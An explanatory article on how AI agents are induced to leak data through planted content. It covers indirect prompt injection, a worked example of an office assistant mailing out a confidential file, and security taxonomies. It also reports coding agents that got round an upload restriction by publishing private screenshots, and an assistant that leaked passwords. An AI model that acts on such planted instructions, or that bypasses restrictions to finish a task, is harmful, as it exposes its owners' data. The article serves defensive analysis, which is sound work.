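# Data-exfiltration traps in AI systems: recognising, classifying and preventing induced data leaks

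## What a data-exfiltration trap is

A data-exfiltration trap is outside content that induces an AI system to send data it can access to an unauthorised recipient. The content may be an email, a web page, a shared document or a reply from an online service. Whoever writes it does not need an account on the system or a stolen password. The system itself fetches the data, using access its owner granted for ordinary work, and sends it out by a route the owner also provided.

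Leaks of this kind became a practical concern when developers began building language models into agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools as well as producing text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches files or sends mail. An agent with access to a company's mail and files can leak far more than a chatbot without tools, which has little to leak beyond its current conversation.

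A data-exfiltration trap requires only an ordinary arrangement, such as an AI office assistant that works for one employee. In this example, the assistant can read a mailbox of 20,000 messages and a drive of 5,000 files, of which 200 are confidential. About 50 messages a day arrive from outside the company, and the assistant can send mail in the employee's name.

### The category and its three conditions

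In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and three other Google DeepMind researchers, writing in their own names, published *AI Agent Traps*. The paper defines an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. The definition excludes text that an agent misunderstands only because of its own limits. The paper sorts traps into six classes according to the part of the agent each one attacks.

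| Class | Part attacked | General mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Exploits differences between what a person sees and what the machine reads |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants wording or framing so that the agent reaches the attacker's conclusion |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupts stored memories, reference documents or learned behaviour |
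| Behavioural control | Action | Issues commands that turn the agent's abilities to the attacker's ends |
| Systemic | Dynamics among many agents | Sets off harmful collective behaviour in agents that share an environment |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to exploit the biases of the person supervising it |

Data-exfiltration traps belong to behavioural control. Their neighbours in that class are embedded jailbreak sequences, which override a model's safety training from within outside material, and sub-agent spawning traps, which get an agent to start further agents that serve the attacker. The six classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, and a jailbreak often prepares the way for a leak. A planted memory can do the same. So "behavioural control" describes the harmful act at the end of an incident, and a second class may describe how the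 attacker got that far. (The security catalogues that MITRE, OWASP and NIST maintain divide the ground along other lines.)

The evidence behind the six classes is uneven. Data exfiltration is well documented, but the paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as largely theoretical. Franklin went further on X, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*.

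For a data-exfiltration trap to work, three things have to be true of the system:

1. An outsider controls some of its input. The office assistant receives about 12,500 outside messages over 250 working days, and any of their senders can put text in front of it.
2. The agent can read private data. Here that means the whole mailbox and the whole drive, including the 200 confidential files.
3. The agent can write or communicate outward. The assistant can send mail.

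Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". All three conditions are part of the system's configuration and are present even when nobody is attacking it. The trap adds the content that leads the model to retrieve private data and transmit it.

Two of the conditions are broader than they look. The first covers all untrusted content, meaning any input that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered, such as a colleague's document with a stranger's comments in it. The third covers every outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the system, including messages, web requests and shared documents. An assistant with its mail tool switched off can still leak data if it can edit a file that outsiders can open. "Unauthorised recipient" is better wording than Franklin and colleagues' reference to an endpoint that the attacker controls, because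 a confidential file on a public page has leaked no matter who owns the page.

### How outside text comes to steer an agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and produces a structured request to use one. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model, where it may influence what comes next. The model itself only produces text, while other software with real permissions acts on that text to access the drive or the mail server.

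Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier actions and of what came back from each, $M_t$ is the agent's stored memory, and $a_t$ is the next action, either a tool call or a message to the user. The three items to the right of the bar make up the context: all the text and other input a model has before it when it produces its next output. The formula has no separate place for text from strangers. When the office assistant opens a message, the body of that message joins $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ as the result of a tool call, and it can then affect every later action in the task.

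An attacker who exploits this is using indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are placed in material the system reads rather than typed by its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the early description of the problem. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to a system could influence it by planting text where the system was likely to retrieve it, and they demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. They also thought an attack was possible against personal assistants that read email, access personal data and send email, as the office assistant does, but they did not carry it out on a real product. Such assistants were only starting to appear at the time.

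Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection as a case where the instruction that caused an agent's action came from a source without authority and the action does not serve the task the user set. Both conditions hold when an agent summarising customer email follows an instruction in one of the messages to mail out customer records. Under this definition, an instruction in outside material is necessary for an indirect injection but not sufficient. An agent cooking from a recipe, for example, should set the oven to the temperature the recipe gives, because doing so serves the user's task.

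The second part is a matter of judgement, and Siu and colleagues are not quite consistent about it. In one example, a recipe site tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation, but their formal definition excuses any outside instruction whose resulting action serves the task, as paying does here. For leaks, their data isolation property provides a clearer test. It requires that every source of the data in a tool call have permission to send data to that call's destination. Sending a confidential file to a stranger fails this test, however plausible the reason given in the surrounding text.

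A model can't simply ignore instructions from strangers. The problem resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They fix the command first and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can enforce a database engine's distinction between commands and data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text so far. Developers can label parts of the context and train models to give some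 parts priority, but David C regards these measures as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

Other work supports the diagnosis. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal representations and found that models infer who is speaking more from how the text is written than from its role label.

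It is less clear whether the limitation is permanent. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's architecture that gives instructions and data different internal representations from the start, and models built this way separated the two better even without dedicated safety training. David C's point is therefore stronger as a claim about current models than about all future ones. But better separation would not prevent every leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do harm through the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. If the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to a supplier, and the assistant takes the supplier's address from a forged message, the contract goes to the wrong address even though the only instruction came from the employee.

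Models have meanwhile become much harder to steer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. This is a large practical gain, but it lacks the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. The general test more closely matches the office assistant's situation, since an attacker who can write to the mailbox can easily try 15 times.

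### The confused deputy

Security engineers described this sort of failure as the confused deputy problem long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing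 data was lost.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's running "with authority stemming from two sources". It used its own licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. The office assistant is in a similar position. It has the employee's authority over mail and files but acts on text from both the employee and strangers, and its tool calls don't record whose instructions they carry out.

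In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Similarly, an assistant that can only read and summarise is a modest risk until an administrator turns on sending. That change meets the third condition, even though the model and the mailbox are the same as the day before.

The analogy has limits. Surapani and colleagues list three differences: an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt; authority is spread over a chain of people, software and services; and the hostile request arrives as content inside a document or message, whereas Hardy's customer asked explicitly. David C adds a fourth difference, which matters more for prevention. Hardy's problem could be fixed with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The program could then use only the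 customer's authority when writing output meant for the customer's file. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects no equivalent fix inside the model, but designers can still narrow the permissions around it.

The term "confused deputy" has two uses. Franklin and colleagues apply it to data-exfiltration traps, where an outsider exploits the agent. Siu and colleagues reserve it for a logged-in user who gets an agent to fetch something beyond that user's own permissions, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary. Hardy's customer, a legitimate user of the compiler, is closer to the narrower use. The term in an incident report therefore does not necessarily mean that an outsider was involved.

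### One leak, followed through

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise the overnight mail. The assistant calls its mail tool, and the new messages enter its context. One of them, from a stranger, contains text meant for the assistant that asks for material from the drive. Attackers do write such messages. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

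A current model will usually ignore the text and finish the summary. If it follows the text instead, it requests a search of the drive. The surrounding software runs that search under the employee's permissions, which cover all 5,000 files, and returns a confidential file to the model's context. At this point nothing has left the company. The model then calls the mail tool, with an outside address as the recipient and the file's contents in the body. The mail server accepts the message because it comes from the employee's authenticated account. The assistant completes the summary, and the employee reads it without noticing anything unusual.

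Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent that should only summarise invoices passes a stranger's request to a second agent with authority over finance, and drops the read-only limit when it does so. In both cases, the service at the end of the chain can verify who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the call. An investigator at the office would face the same difficulty, because the drive's log shows a permitted read and the mail server's log shows a permitted message. To recognise the leak, the investigator would have to see that both entries followed the arrival of the outside message, and know that the employee had asked for a summary, which required neither action.

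## Deciding whether a leak belongs to the category

An investigator has to rule out other explanations before calling a leak like the office assistant's a data-exfiltration trap. The assistant may have made a mistake, the employee may have asked for the message, or a thief may have been using the account. To tell these cases apart, the investigator asks four questions in order and stops at the first "no", which indicates what kind of case it is.

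| Question | What a "no" makes the case |
|---|---|
| Did data reach an unauthorised recipient? | No leak. If someone planted content and it failed, the case is an attempt. |
| Did the system have legitimate access to the data? | An intrusion or another kind of theft, in which the data came from somewhere the system had no permission to read |
| Did outside content induce the transfer? | An agent error, a user's own disclosure, an access-control or configuration fault, or ordinary malware |
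| Did someone place the content for that purpose? | An accidental inducement, in which the agent acted on material that its author wrote for another reason |

The order runs from what logs record to what an investigator must infer. A mail log shows the recipient, and permission settings show what the system could read. Finding the cause takes more work because the investigator must compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. The author's purpose is even harder to establish because the author is often anonymous.

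"Legitimate access" here means access that the owner granted, wisely or not. The office assistant may not need the 200 confidential files, but it has permission to read them. A stricter definition would exclude the systems with the most excessive permissions, which are most at risk.

"Induce" covers misleading information as well as instructions. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that encounter deceptive material while doing security work. It gives the example of a forged log entry that marks a problem as fixed. The entry can end an investigation without telling the agent to stop. The forged message that misdirects a contract works the same way.

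The test is therefore whether the data would have gone to that recipient without the outside content. An investigator can borrow a method from Golinelli and colleagues, who ran the same task with and without the planted item and counted a model's results only on tasks it could solve without the item. The planted items barely affected some combinations of model and task, while in others the agent followed the decoy. A single replay of an incident therefore proves little, and an investigator would need several runs of each version.

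Levi's *GitLost* describes a case in which the answer to all four questions is clearly yes. Noma Security, a company that tests AI systems, found that a stranger could post an issue (a public bug report or request) in an organisation's public code repository and get GitHub's agent to release data from the same organisation's private repositories. The agent had access to the private data, the issue caused the release, and its author wrote it to have that effect. The author was a researcher who meant no harm, but the last question is about the content's purpose and does not require malice.

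### When sender and recipient are both authorised users

The word "unauthorised" is hardest to apply inside an organisation, where everyone has an account. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a standard for such cases, under which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Her later work describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent. A change in any of these can make a proper flow improper. A family doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist who will treat the patient, but not to the patient's employer.

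Suppose the employee with the office assistant works in personnel, and one of the confidential files is a colleague's sick note. A project manager emails to ask when the colleague's report will be ready, and the assistant replies with an explanation that quotes the note. This is a leak even though the manager is an authorised user of the company's systems, because staff hand in sick notes so that personnel can administer leave, and telling a project manager about an illness is not part of that.

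This example is an accidental inducement, because the manager only wanted a date. It would be a data-exfiltration trap if the manager had put a comment in a shared document to make the assistant send the note. A colleague counts as an outsider, because an outsider is anyone other than the user and operator whom the assistant serves. If the personnel employee instead asks the assistant for a file that the employee isn't permitted to access, the request comes from the user, so the case is an access-control failure, which some writers call a confused deputy.

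Under contextual integrity, some transfers out of the company are also appropriate. If the company sends its payroll to an outside accountant every month, the accountant is a proper recipient even without an account on the system.

Siu and colleagues' data isolation property lets software check each transfer against a set of permissions, and Nissenbaum's account helps people decide what those permissions should be. Her account can't settle every case, because norms are often unwritten and departments may disagree about them. Nissenbaum accepted that a new kind of flow may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm, so an unusual transfer is not automatically a leak. Her theory concerns personal information, whereas many leaks involve passwords or designs. An investigator can still apply most of the theory to a password by asking who may hold the password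 and on what condition.

### Leaks outside the category

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text, and researchers have recovered personal details by querying models repeatedly. In this kind of leak, called extraction of memorised training data, the text comes from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It doesn't come from a file that the owner let the system read, so there is no permission for the owner to withdraw. There is usually no outside content either, because the person extracting the text types the queries.

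Theft of model weights normally doesn't meet the access criterion either. The thief copies the model file, typically with stolen credentials or an insider's help, without any action by the model. The one exception is when planted text gets a coding agent to upload weights from company storage that it has permission to read. The weights are then the data that the trap obtained.

A user who pastes a password into a public chatbot has sent it themselves. The chatbot's provider may be an unauthorised recipient, but no outside content led an AI system to send anything. If a fraudulent email persuaded the user to paste the password, the case is phishing, because the email deceived a person.

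Users can also disclose secrets without noticing. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent stored secrets in a settings file on developers' machines, and how copies reached public repositories. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 in places such as the repositories' edit histories and saved transcripts of conversations with agents. These leaks are configuration faults because they resulted from where the software stored the secrets and what the developers later published.

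A leak may also be the agent's own mistake. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that a coding assistant, unable to find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the variables on the PC (named settings where programs often keep credentials) and leaked live passwords. The missing file prompted the search and no attacker was involved, so the case is an agent error. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, which shows that a leak can recur without another attempt by an outsider.

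An investigator of such a case would still have to establish where the passwords went. If they appeared only in a transcript that the developer alone could read, they may not have reached an unauthorised recipient. This needs checking because Apiiro found that some developers had stored their transcripts in public repositories.

Agents can cause large leaks by mistake. Glow's *PixelLeak* reported in September 2026 that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked for screenshots to show colleagues that a change worked. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, while coding agents work from a command line. Some agents avoided this restriction by posting the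 images publicly. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and put a utility company's billing records in it.

Glow's researchers reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent could not attach its screenshots from a private repository, so it created a public one. Nobody had planted anything in the test. This is good evidence that an obstacle and a helpful agent are enough to cause a leak, so an investigator should not presume an attack. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, although the count is not limited to leaks and Cyera sells data security products.

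### Cases that can fall on either side

Sometimes a stranger asks an agent for data and gets it. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) describes a pattern that Noma Security calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. The stranger sends an ordinary request through a route that needs no login, such as a support inbox or a web form. An automated workflow carries out the request with its own credentials. The model does what the workflow's designers built it to do, and nobody has tricked it.

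The definition of a data-exfiltration trap does not require trickery, so an email that openly asks for confidential data can still qualify. The classification depends on whom the workflow serves. If it reads the inbox on behalf of support staff and uses their authority, a stranger's email is outside content, and an email written to obtain confidential data meets all four conditions. If the operator built the system to serve whoever writes in, the stranger is its user, and the leak is an access-control failure. An example is a shop's public chatbot that gives someone another customer's order history on request. Some support inboxes fit both descriptions, and the best evidence is then the operator's own account of the workflow's purpose.

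The first kind of case also shows that a data-exfiltration trap need not involve indirect prompt injection. Siu and colleagues count an outside instruction as an injection only if the resulting action fails to serve the assigned task, and here the task is to answer requests. An investigator therefore can't rely on finding suspicious text. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, told Alger that these requests produce "zero adversarial signal at the model layer". Logs of the kind Jeremy London of Keeper Security recommends provide better evidence, because they record who started a request, which identity executed it, what data it touched and why the system allowed it.

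A leak through a malicious tool is a data-exfiltration trap if the agent leaked the data because of outside content, such as the tool's own text. For example, a tool's description or reply may lead an agent to fetch private files and send them elsewhere. But a translation tool may do its job while its code secretly copies every document to the tool's author. The agent sent the document because the user wanted a translation, so no content induced the theft. Security teams would call this a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack that arrives through a component the victim chose to install.

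Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that checked developers' computers for installed AI agents and prompted them to list files likely to contain secrets. The attacker's prompts steered the agents, but the malware was already running on the computers, and it used the agents to find files, not to send them. The case therefore belongs with malware, and an incident record can note the agents' part in the search.

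An attacker can prepare a leak months in advance by corrupting a model's training data so that the model sends files to a certain address whenever a particular phrase appears. If the phrase appears in a user's ordinary request, the case is training-data poisoning, because the altered model caused the leak. If the attacker sends the phrase in an email that the agent reads, the case is a data-exfiltration trap made possible by poisoning, because the email is outside content placed to induce a transfer. An investigator who recorded only the email would leave the altered model in service.

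### Whether intent should matter

At about a third of the organisations in the PixelLeak case, developers were running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Markovic reports that at several large organisations the agents found the tool themselves. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week. Outside content shaped these leaks, but neither Glow nor Markovic reports that gitshot's author built it to collect other people's images, so the cases are accidental inducements. If evidence emerged that the author had built it as bait, the same uploads would be classified as data-exfiltration traps.

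A leak does the same harm whether or not the tool's author intended it, and a control that stops an agent from publishing private screenshots works in both cases. These are reasons to leave intent out of the definition. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out a precedent: two US agencies, CISA and NIST, and the CERT security centre define an insider threat by a person's access, not their intent. McDaniel argues that AI agents now fit this definition.

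An attacker who succeeds once is likely to try again with different wording, and may have sent the same content to other targets, while the author of an innocent web page will do neither. If the test ignored purpose, the category would also include every email footer and instruction manual that an agent misapplied, and a count of incidents would be a poor measure of how often people attack these systems. McDaniel's scheme reintroduces intent at the next level down, where it sorts agents' behaviour into accidental, negligent and collusive threats.

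It is better to keep asking whether the author intended a leak, and to judge this from the content. Suppose a supplier's email footer asks for copies of all project documents to be sent to an archive address, and the office assistant sends a confidential file there. A human reader would understand the footer as a request for that project's paperwork, which suggests an innocent author. Intent is more likely if the text addresses an AI assistant, asks for data unrelated to the supplier's business, or gives an address with no connection to the supplier. The same request in several messages from unrelated senders would also suggest a plan.

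If three of the answers are yes but the purpose is unknown, an investigator should record the case as a suspected data-exfiltration trap. The uncertainty need not delay the response, because the company has to revoke exposed passwords and close the route as soon as it knows that data has reached the wrong recipient.

### Other uses of the word "trap"

Security teams also plant false content to catch intruders. A honeytoken, for example, is a fake record or credential that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it suggests an intruder. Varadarajan recommends planting decoys such as invented email threads between executives, to catch requests that otherwise look normal. An alert that an agent has opened a decoy file may be the first sign of a data-exfiltration trap. It may equally come from an agent that searches too widely, as the coding assistant with the missing configuration file did.

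In evaluation suites, a trap is a test case. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a "trap library" of prepared challenges that a testing system puts to an agent over a multi-turn conversation. The tests cover customer support, medical triage, privacy and security, and code generation, and an agent can fail one without sending data anywhere. Golinelli and colleagues' traps are misleading items, such as false answers and decoy pages, inside hacking exercises. Agents that still solved an exercise typically needed 20 more turns when a trap was present. An agent reported to have fallen for a trap may therefore only have wasted time or submitted a wrong answer.

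## Choosing a taxonomy and recording a case in it

An investigator who classifies a leak as a data-exfiltration trap usually has to record it under other organisations' taxonomies too. A customer may ask for OWASP numbers in a security questionnaire, while companies that share threat reports may want ATLAS codes. These taxonomies use different criteria, so the same leak gets a different label in each.

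Five schemes are relevant here. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI 100-2 taxonomy. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has one list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and another for agents. Microsoft has a taxonomy of the ways agents fail.

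| Scheme | Current edition | Sorts by | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | The attacker's technique | Reconstructing an incident step by step and planning how to detect the next one |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | The attacker's goal | Risk assessments and policy |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Priority among risks to an application | Deciding what to fix first and answering customers or auditors |
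| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Priority among risks from a model that acts | The same decisions for agents |
| Microsoft's agent failure modes | June 2026 | The way the system fails | Reviewing a design before release |

### Sorting by technique

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. It grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as collecting data or exfiltrating it, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. MITRE gives each technique a code and a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. "Demonstrated" means that someone has shown the technique working on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that attackers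 have used it in a real incident.

AML.T0085, Data from AI Services, covers an attacker's use of an organisation's own AI service to collect data the service can reach, which may include sources that an ordinary user can't open. One sub-technique covers the document databases that models search for reference material, and another covers an agent's tools. In the July 2026 data file, the technique and both sub-techniques are rated Demonstrated.

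AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers sending the data out. The data may leave through any tool that can write, such as one that sends mail, edits a document or updates a customer record. The technique's rating is Realized.

AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering, covers leaks that do not require a tool for sending data. The model's reply refers to an image on an outside server, and the user's application loads the image without a click from the user. The request for the image carries private data to the server. The technique's rating is Demonstrated.

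AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage, is older and much broader. It covers any prompt that induces a model to reveal sensitive information, including text memorised in training, although leaks of memorised text fall outside the category of data-exfiltration traps. The code is still in use and appears in the July 2026 file as something an attacker might combine with a self-replicating prompt. It is a poor choice for an induced leak when T0086 or T0077 fits, because it doesn't specify how the data got out.

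The Realized rating for T0086 shows that attackers have stolen data through agents' tools, but it doesn't by itself show that they used planted text to do so. MITRE applies the code both when attackers use planted text to misuse a legitimate tool and when the tool itself is malicious. A translation tool that secretly copies documents to its author might therefore count, although no outside content induced the agent to leak anything.

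The date a code was introduced also affects comparisons between years. MITRE added T0077 in April 2025, and T0085 and T0086 in September 2025. If a register shows no T0086 cases in 2024 and 20 in 2026, the increase may be due only to the new code, because an investigator in 2024 would have had to use something like T0057.

The tactic descriptions can also be misleading. MITRE describes exfiltration as the theft of "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system", which would exclude a supplier's contract. The individual techniques do cover ordinary business data, so an investigator should rely on the technique descriptions.

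ATLAS suits an incident team because it keeps the steps of an attack separate, and someone could have noticed or stopped the attack at each step. It is less useful for choosing a control. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has a page for T0086, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, but the page repeats the definition and does not yet link the technique to anything a defender could protect.

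### Sorting by the attacker's goal

In the NIST taxonomy, an attack's main heading is the property that the attacker wants to violate. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, name four goals for attacks on generative AI:

- availability breakdown, which stops people from using the system;
- integrity violation, which makes the system produce what the attacker wants;
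- privacy compromise, which gives the attacker restricted information;
- misuse enablement, which removes the owner's limits on what the system will do.

They also classify attacks by what the attacker can control. The capability that matters for induced leaks is "resource control", the ability to alter a document, web page or other material that the model will read.

An induced leak is normally an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) whose goal is privacy compromise (NISTAML.03). Two narrower codes separate leaks by where the data came from. NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources, applies when the system leaks data from a store it can reach. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model in an email program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, which is very similar to the office assistant's case. NISTAML.036, leaking information from user interactions, applies when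 the model obtains information from the user in conversation and passes it on. Researchers demonstrated this with a model that persuaded users to give their names. The distinction is worth recording because tighter permissions on the drive would prevent some leaks of the first kind but none of the second.

NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under availability, integrity and privacy because the same method can serve all three goals. A count of NISTAML.015 cases can therefore include attacks that leaked nothing. A single leak can also fall under two goals. The office assistant did a stranger's task in place of the employee's, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as an integrity attack. Because that task was to disclose a file, it was also a privacy attack. Privacy compromise is the better main heading for this case because the attacker wanted the data.

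Vassilev and colleagues limit the NIST taxonomy to attacks, so the accidental uploads in the PixelLeak case have no NIST code. The document dates from March 2025, gives agents less than a page and describes research on agent security as being at an early stage. But attackers' goals change more slowly than their techniques, and the privacy codes fit a 2026 office assistant easily, so the scheme suits a risk assessment that has to last several years. NIST offers it as voluntary guidance.

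### Ranking risks to an application

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. The list is meant for setting priorities, and its ten entries mix causes, weaknesses and consequences. A single induced leak can easily match three entries.

LLM01, prompt injection, is a cause. It covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether the input comes from the user or from material the model retrieves.

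LLM02, sensitive information disclosure, is a consequence in which confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that these channels include logs, records of the model's reasoning and the arguments of tool calls, as well as the final answer. The office assistant's leak counts as LLM02 because the call to the mail tool contained confidential text, even though the summary to the employee did not.

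LLM03, excessive agency, means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. This weakness exists before anything goes wrong. Respan's example is an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email from it. The entry applies regardless of why the model misbehaved, so it can cover accidental leaks that have no NIST code.

LLM08, hidden context exposure, covers material that the application places in the model's context without showing it to the user, including the operator's instructions, tool descriptions and internal policy text. The 2025 edition had a narrower entry for leaks of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. LLM08 would apply if a stranger's email got the office assistant to reveal its instructions. It would not apply to a confidential file from the drive, because the file is company data and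 not part of the assistant's set-up. If the instructions contained a password, the case would also belong under LLM02, because according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an exposed credential is a sensitive disclosure in its own right.

LLM10, improper output handling, fell from fifth place to tenth, but Invicti reports that it now covers applications that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. ATLAS calls this route T0077. A team that reviewed only the top five entries would miss it.

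### How OWASP produced the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions relied on a vote by practitioners. For 2026 the project also examined actual incidents. OWASP's announcement (2026) refers only to "thousands" of them, but Steve Wilson, who founded the list, gave ReversingLabs exact figures. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort.

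The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. Invicti, which quotes the OWASP report at length, gives the same totals and weights. In symbols, an entry's score is

$$S = 0.75\,V + 0.25\,I$$

where $V$ is its standing in the vote and $I$ is its standing in the incident record. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry when belief and evidence were far apart, but they didn't want one unusual year to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

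Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The project calls this a defence effect. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

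The defence effect is plausible, but a low count can't establish it. The count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks, like the employee with the office assistant, or noticed and told nobody. Classification may also lower the count, because an injected leak filed under its consequence counts towards sensitive information disclosure instead of prompt injection. It is unclear how often this happened in OWASP's data, but it would produce the pattern the project found, because sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency both scored high on incidents.

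The project cannot have applied the weights to simple list positions. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, which gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. An entry that came second on both would score 2.0 and overtake it. Sensitive information disclosure looks like such an entry, since OWASP found that the vote and the incidents agreed closely on it, yet it finished behind prompt injection. So the project must either have combined something finer than positions, such as vote shares, or have adjusted the result for the defence effect. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank, which suggests finer scores. Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason that prompt injection stayed first, which suggests an adjustment.

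The severity of a leak depends on what data leaked and who received it, not on the rank of its category, so a leak coded LLM02 may be trivial and one coded LLM10 disastrous. The ranking is better evidence of where experienced teams are spending their effort than of how often each kind of failure occurs.

### Schemes for systems that act

OWASP's LLM list covers models that are components inside an application, and its agentic list covers models that act as agents, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the agentic list to 9 December 2025 and describes the two lists as designed for use together. The office assistant is clearly an agent, so its leak belongs on the agentic list, but a customer may still ask for the LLM list's entry numbers.

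Four of the agentic entries can apply to induced leaks:

- **ASI01, agent goal hijack:** outside content changes what the agent is trying to do.
- **ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, within the permissions it already has.
- **ASI03, identity and privilege abuse:** someone exploits an agent's identity, or permissions passed to it by others, to gain access they should not have.
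- **ASI06, memory and context poisoning:** someone corrupts information that the agent stores and uses again later.

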